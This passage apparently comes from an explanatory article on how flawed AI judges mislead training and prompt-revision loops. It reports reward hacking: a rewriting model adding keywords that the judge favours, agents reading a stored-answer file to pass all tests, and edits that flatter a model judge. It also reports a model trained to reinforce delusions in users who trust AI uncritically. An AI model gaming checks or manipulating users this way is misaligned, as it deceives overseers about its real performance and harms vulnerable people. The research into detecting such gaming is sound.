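The method is attractive mainly because a developer can ask the evaluator about more than the final answer. In one test, Rentschler and Roberts gave the generator the true answer to each problem during training and a random answer during testing. Models rewarded for correct answers learned to justify whatever answer they received, whether the reward came from an answer key or from the evaluator. A model rewarded for solutions that led logically from the question to an answer largely ignored the random answer and solved more than 80%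 of the problems correctly.

Another experiment combined known answers with a question about whether the supplied text supported the response. Accuracy on FaithEval, which includes passages that contradict common knowledge, was 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for known answers alone. However, the extra question lowered average accuracy on eight ordinary reading tests from 62.1% to 57.0%. Most of that loss came from DROP, where accuracy fell by more than half.

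### When the loop rewrites prompts

A flawed judge can also mislead a system whose weights never change. In a prompt-revising loop, one model rewrites another's instructions, and the system keeps the new version if its score improves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops, mostly to review contracts and check compliance.

In one loop, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each faulty clause with a human reviewer's. The model rewriting the agent's prompt identified keywords that the judge favoured, and added an instruction to open every explanation with boilerplate containing them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding faults did not improve.

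One failure, in an early prototype, did not come from the judge. The rewriting model replaced an entire scoring guide for code quality with a placeholder. The resulting outputs contained no usable ratings, so the evaluation program silently filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt. Replacing a judge with a fixed program does not protect against such failures if nobody has considered how the program handles bad input.

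In another case, agents found a file of stored answers and passed all 47 contract tests. Without access to files, they passed 68.1%. A badly written test exposed the cheating, because no honest analysis could produce its expected answer. Wahi now plants such impossible tests so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Wahi rewrote the judge's scoring guide over several versions, tightening definitions, capping the scores for known defects and adding verification steps, but none of these changes helped. The only gain came from having the judge write its reasons before its score. Exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 23 of 54 code repositories to 28, though it had already been 25 with the original prompt. A model also produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so this is modest evidence. The change is weaker than making a judge commit to its own answer, because the judge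 still forms its view while reading the work it is assessing.

Wahi's later system keeps a model as reviewer but lets fixed checks overrule it. These checks stopped or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. Six were edits that the reviewer had approved but that lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total of 13 may be too high, because it includes the broken scoring guide, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human audit caught.

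*Local-First RSI* (Wang and Kong, 2026) compared a fixed program and a model as judges of the same edits. The loop ran on a laptop and revised a small model's prompt for condensing text. The program counted how many required facts and rules the condensed text kept. In three trials, the researchers mixed one real improvement with several edits designed to win a judge's approval without improving the result, such as by adding flattery or repeating the judge's vocabulary.

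| Judge | Empty edits kept | Real improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 0 of 11 | 3 of 3 trials |
| 32-billion-parameter model | 8 of 11 | 0 of 3 trials |

In the first trial, the real improvement raised the program's score by 1.07 on a scale of 0 to 2 but lowered the model's rating by 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 10. The flattering edit raised the model's rating by 3 points.

The program has a perfect record partly because its own score determined which edits counted as real or empty. The model's failure is more informative, although the 11 empty edits came from only five designs. Wang and Kong planted those edits, so the comparison doesn't show how often a loop would find them by itself.

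One advantage of revising prompts over training weights is that people can read the result. The post *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes rewarding a model for reinforcing delusional beliefs, but only in users who trusted AI uncritically. After reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning rarely explained why it treated users differently. When GEPA, a program that optimises prompts, was run with the same reward, it wrote the strategy into the prompt in plain language. Deleting those instructions stopped the behaviour.
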